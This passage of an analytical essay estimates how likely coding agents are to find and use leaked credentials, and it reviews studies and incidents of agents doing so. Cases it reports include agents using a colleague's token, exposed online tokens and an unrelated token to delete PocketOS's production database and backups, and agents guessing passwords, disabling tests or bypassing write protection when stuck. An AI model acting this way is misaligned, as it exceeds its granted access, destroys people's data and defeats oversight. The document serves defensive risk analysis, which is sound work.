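One secret per affected repository is probably too few. The 57,000 secrets from the GitLab scan were in 7,871 repositories, which is about seven each. If each of seven secrets has a 12% chance of working, at least one works in 59% of affected repositories (1 − 0.88⁷). The table shows how much this matters for an agent with five repositories:

| Source of the repositories | Any secret | A live one, if one secret each | A live one, if seven each |
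|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian's customers | 86% | 18% | 65% |
| Open GitLab servers | 47% | 7% | 31% |
| Public GitHub | 25% | 3% | 15% |

Only in the GitLab row do all the figures come from the same scan. The 12% and the average of seven secrets in the other two rows are also GitLab's, and nobody has shown that they apply elsewhere. The figures in the last column are probably too high, because an average of seven can come from a few repositories with hundreds of secrets and many with one or two.

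The 12% is probably too low, because 37,000 of the 57,000 secrets were generic. GitGuardian usually can't test generic secrets automatically, so they count as not live by default. If all the working secrets were among the 20,000 specific ones, about a third of those 20,000 worked.

### Repositories that share a team

Five repositories from the same team aren't independent, because the same people wrote them, often by copying settings from one to the next. Suppose 30% of teams have secrets in 80% of their repositories, and the other teams have secrets in about 12% of theirs. The average is still 32.2%, but the chance that five repositories from one team contain at least one secret falls from 86% to 62%. If every team had secrets in either all of its repositories or none, the chance would be 32%.

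The estimate for live credentials changes much less with this kind of clustering. With one secret per affected repository, it falls from 18% to 17% in the first case and to 15% in the extreme case. Live credentials are rare enough that five repositories seldom contain two, so clustering them only slightly lowers the chance that five repositories contain at least one.

It matters more if the repositories contain the same secret. If a team uses one database password in all five, it works either everywhere or nowhere, and the chance of finding a live credential is only 3.9%. Some reuse happens, since duplicated secrets made up 15.6% of the policy breaches GitGuardian found among customers using its product for managing such credentials. That figure is a share of breaches, not of secrets, so it can't be used to correct the estimate.

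The estimate also falls because some secrets remain only in a repository's history, and an agent fixing a bug mostly reads current files. In the 2019 scan of GitHub, owners had removed 19% of newly leaked secrets from the current version after 16 days. If the same share applied here, the 18% would fall to about 15%. Owners may remove many more over several years. But an agent that looks up when a bug first appeared may also read old commits.

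### What an agent reads

Even a small amount of reading can turn up a secret that has many copies. GitGuardian reports that each live secret on the machines hit by the Shai-Hulud 2 malware was in about eight places. If an agent reads a random tenth of the places where copies might be, it misses any one copy 90% of the time, and misses all eight only 43% of the time:

1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57, or 57%

With a single copy the chance would be 10%.

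The real chance could easily be lower. One machine probably has fewer than eight copies, and an agent working in a project folder has little reason to look in places such as shell profiles and tool caches. If only two of the eight copies were in the project folder, the chance would be 19%.

Agents choose which files to read, and this can considerably raise their chance of reading a secret. At the large software company whose scanner blocked uploads, configuration files made up 14.6% of the files scanned but 62.1% of those flagged. Suppose an agent reads a tenth of all files but 40% of the configuration files, because it needs to know how the program connects to other systems. If secrets are distributed like the flagged files, the agent has a 27% chance of reading a secret that appears in only one file, compared with 10% if it read files at random.

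There is little direct evidence on what agents read. The security firm Grith recorded the low-level operations of coding agents during typical development tasks. According to AI Productivity, Claude Code tried 752 times to read the environment variables of running programs and succeeded 256 times, while OpenAI's Codex never tried. These figures count file operations, and a single command that scans every running program could account for hundreds of them, so they don't show how many passwords reached the model.

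A test task in *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a secret can spread. The task was to move an old database to a new design, and the project folder contained an environment file with production credentials. All four coding agents opened the file and copied a live connection string into their output, although they could have used the variable's name instead. Opening the file was arguably part of the job, because the prompt told them to reuse existing configuration, but copying the password was not. Their output then contained another copy of the password that a later agent could find.

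An agent can also receive a secret without opening any file. For example, some of the skills described in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* print credentials when an agent runs them.

Laptops may matter more than repositories. Early customers of one scanner had an average of 150 secrets per laptop. If 11% of those worked, as in the Shai-Hulud 2 data, each laptop would hold about 16 live credentials. An agent with a 1% chance of reading each one would have about a 15% chance of coming across at least one. On a laptop with 50 secrets, the chance would be about 5%.

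### Agents that used credentials they were not given

An agent that reads a credential may not use it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) is the most useful test of this. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, stopped each partway, and had one model continue the work while another wrote the user's messages and the results of commands. In one scenario the user asks the agent to upload its changes. The agent's own credential fails, and a colleague's working one is in a nearby file.

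Three recent models each used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of their 100 sessions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often, in 6. The ranking of the models is uncertain because 6 sessions in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 12%, and 1 in 100 with a rate of up to 5%. In one session, DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned that switching accounts might be risky and then did it anyway. When the simulated user objected, it used the colleague's account again to undo the change.

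These figures are rates per session, not per credential found. In some sessions the agent never ran a command that would have shown it the colleague's credential, and Lim and Neo don't say how many. If the agent never saw the credential in half the sessions, agents that did see it used it 2% to 12% of the time. But the scenario gave them an unusually strong reason to use it, so the rate in ordinary work could be far lower.

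AI companies have reported similar behaviour, but as individual cases and not as rates. Anthropic published a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The American Bazaar reports that the model used a GitHub token that was not its own in one case, and in another used a Slack token from its environment to reach systems it was not supposed to access. Anthropic called the model "overly agentic" at times in the card, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, cited by Lim and Neo, describes an agent that copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job, although the user had only asked it to keep the job alive.

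In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reported more serious cases, in which its agents had used exposed tokens they found online. The first was in May, during an ordinary training task for which a file was missing. Agents did it again during later cybersecurity evaluations, which ran with some safeguards switched off and led to a break-in at Hugging Face.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four serious incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems, all in cybersecurity evaluations that had internet access by mistake. The search first picked out transcripts with signs of internet access and then looked for incidents of similar severity, so it could have missed an agent that quietly used a colleague's password on an internal system. These counts therefore don't give the rate at which agents misuse credentials. In the same assessment, the company says that an earlier model,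 Claude Mythos Preview, had searched for user credentials.

### The PocketOS deletion

The best-documented case from ordinary work happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor deleted the company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds (OECD, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026). The outage lasted 30 hours.

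According to the company's founder, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, looked for a token that would allow this, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token was created for adding and removing website addresses, but it also worked for deleting storage. Railway, the hosting provider, confirms that the agent used a token stored on disk.

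All six conditions held. Removing the token from the disk, limiting it to website addresses or letting it expire would each have prevented the data loss. The provider later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware, so the lasting damage was smaller than the first reports suggested.

PocketOS is a single case, so it doesn't give a rate. As in most of the other cases, though, the agent was stuck because a login had failed, a file was missing or a job had stalled, and a credential gave it a way to continue. How often agents use the credentials they find therefore probably depends a great deal on how often they run into such obstacles.

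### A rough figure for the whole chain

Suppose an agent does one task in one internal repository, which has a 32.2% chance of containing a single secret. If the agent reads a tenth of the files and 12% of secrets work, its chance of coming across a live credential is:

0.322 × 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.0039, or about 1 in 260

The credential must also give the agent access it didn't already have. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of live secrets have inherently low impact, but implies elsewhere in the same report that about half do. Neither figure accounts for the access an agent already had, so 50% to 90% is only a stand-in for the share of credentials that would be useful. If the chance that the agent uses the credential is 1% to 6%, the probability of the whole chain is between about 1 in 52,000 and 1 in 4,800 per task.

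At a company whose agents complete 1,000 tasks a day, that would mean a case every five to fifty days. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It is too high if agents rarely run into a failed login, and too low if repositories contain many secrets or agents go looking for them. It also assumes that tasks are independent, but a thousand tasks in the same clean repository would produce no cases.

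### What would lower the chance

Most of the effects in this table come from the calculations above and not from experiments on agents:

| Change | Effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Access to one repository instead of five | Chance of a live credential falls from 18% to 4% | Calculation, one secret each |
| One copy of a secret instead of eight | Chance of reading it falls from 57% to 10% | Calculation, random reading |
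| Mostly short-lived credentials | Chance of a live credential falls from 18% to about 2% | Calculation, if 1% work instead of 12% |
| Narrower scopes | Less damage, same chance of finding a credential | No measured effect on agents |
| A tool for asking a person for help | Undesired requests fall from 3.89% to 0.68% of runs | Experiment on blocked agents |

The figure of 1% for short-lived credentials comes from the build logs of the tj-actions attack, where 77% of the secrets were temporary tokens. Owners had probably revoked some of the others, so expiry is probably not the only reason the figure is low. Expiry also protects less against an agent than against a thief who reads the log a week later, because an agent running inside a build can find that build's token while it still works.

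Short-lived credentials are still uncommon among the tools that agents connect to. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, a system that can issue tokens with limited permissions and lifetimes. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway began promoting an MCP server that uses short-lived tokens and asks the user to approve their scope. Railway also made deletions reversible for 48 hours, which limits the damage an agent can do with any credential it finds.

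Narrower scopes would have helped PocketOS more than anything else on this list except removing the token, but the provider has to offer them and the developer has to choose them.

A clean workspace contains only what the task needs, for example the current files of one repository in a fresh container. It leaves out old commits, command history and the logs of earlier agents. No published experiment seems to compare how many credentials agents read when they do the same tasks in clean and ordinary workspaces. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run, since researchers could plant fake credentials and record which ones the agents opened.

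The best-measured change affects what agents do when they are stuck. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models repair tasks and then broke something in the environment, such as by making the source files read-only. An agent usually had enough evidence that it was stuck after seven or eight steps, but about a third of runs that needed outside help continued until they used up their budget. Some agents guessed passwords, read protected credentials or disabled tests, and every undesired request that the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck.

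Adding a tool for asking a person for help, along with instructions saying that an unfinished task was acceptable, cut these requests by more than four fifths, from 3.89% to 0.68%. These figures aren't rates of credential use, because they also cover tampering with tests and include requests that the system refused. The tool had almost no effect on Qwen3-Coder-30B, one of the smaller models, which rarely used it.

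Written rules have mixed results. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, agents bypassed a file's write protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. After the researchers added an explicit rule against this, two models stopped, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions. Nobody tested a rule about credentials, so one might work better or worse.

Software that asks the user before continuing may help too, but the evidence conflicts. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and counted actions that went beyond the request, most of which had nothing to do with credentials. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had a rate of 0.2% to 4.5%, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three agent programs that don't ask. But in the *SNARE* tests, by several of the same researchers, OpenHands had the highest rate, 57.2% with one model. Those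 tests steered each agent towards the situations where it failed most often and counted any file it added without being asked, so neither the 57.2% nor the overall rate of 19.5% is a base rate. Still, if asking the user were a reliable protection, OpenHands should not have had the lowest rate in one set of tests and the highest in the other.

### Listing an agent's permissions

A list of what an agent may do normally contains the access that somebody granted it. Because of ambient authority, such a list can leave out the most powerful access the agent has. For the shop's agent, a more complete list might look like this:

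| Access | Where it comes from | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Shop repository | Granted by the developer | Reading and changing code |
| Orders database, read-only account | Granted by the developer | Reading orders |
| Orders database, shop's account | Password in .env | Changing and deleting orders |
| GitHub, developer's own account | Token in her command history | Changing all her private repositories |

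The credentials in the last two rows belong on the list even if the agent has never used them. The developer can find them by running a secret scanner inside the agent's session, with access to the same files and environment variables. She can then check with each service what its credential permits. A secret that no service can check should stay on the list until someone knows what it gives access to.

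A scan like this will miss some secrets. The best scanner in the 2023 comparison found 88% of them. At that rate, if the agent can read ten secrets, the chance that the scan misses at least one is 72% (1 − 0.88¹⁰). The scan also can't find access that comes from a running program instead of a stored string.

Testing what the agent should *not* be able to do can catch some of these cases. *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials* (2026) describes such a test. The author gave an agent a GitHub token with limited scope, had it restart a program in an existing terminal session, and then checked from that session whether the agent could open private repositories that its token didn't cover. The shop's developer could run a similar test from her agent's session by trying to delete a dummy order, using only what the agent can find there. She would have to repeat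 the test whenever the workspace changes, since the agent's own logs may by then contain a password that wasn't there before.
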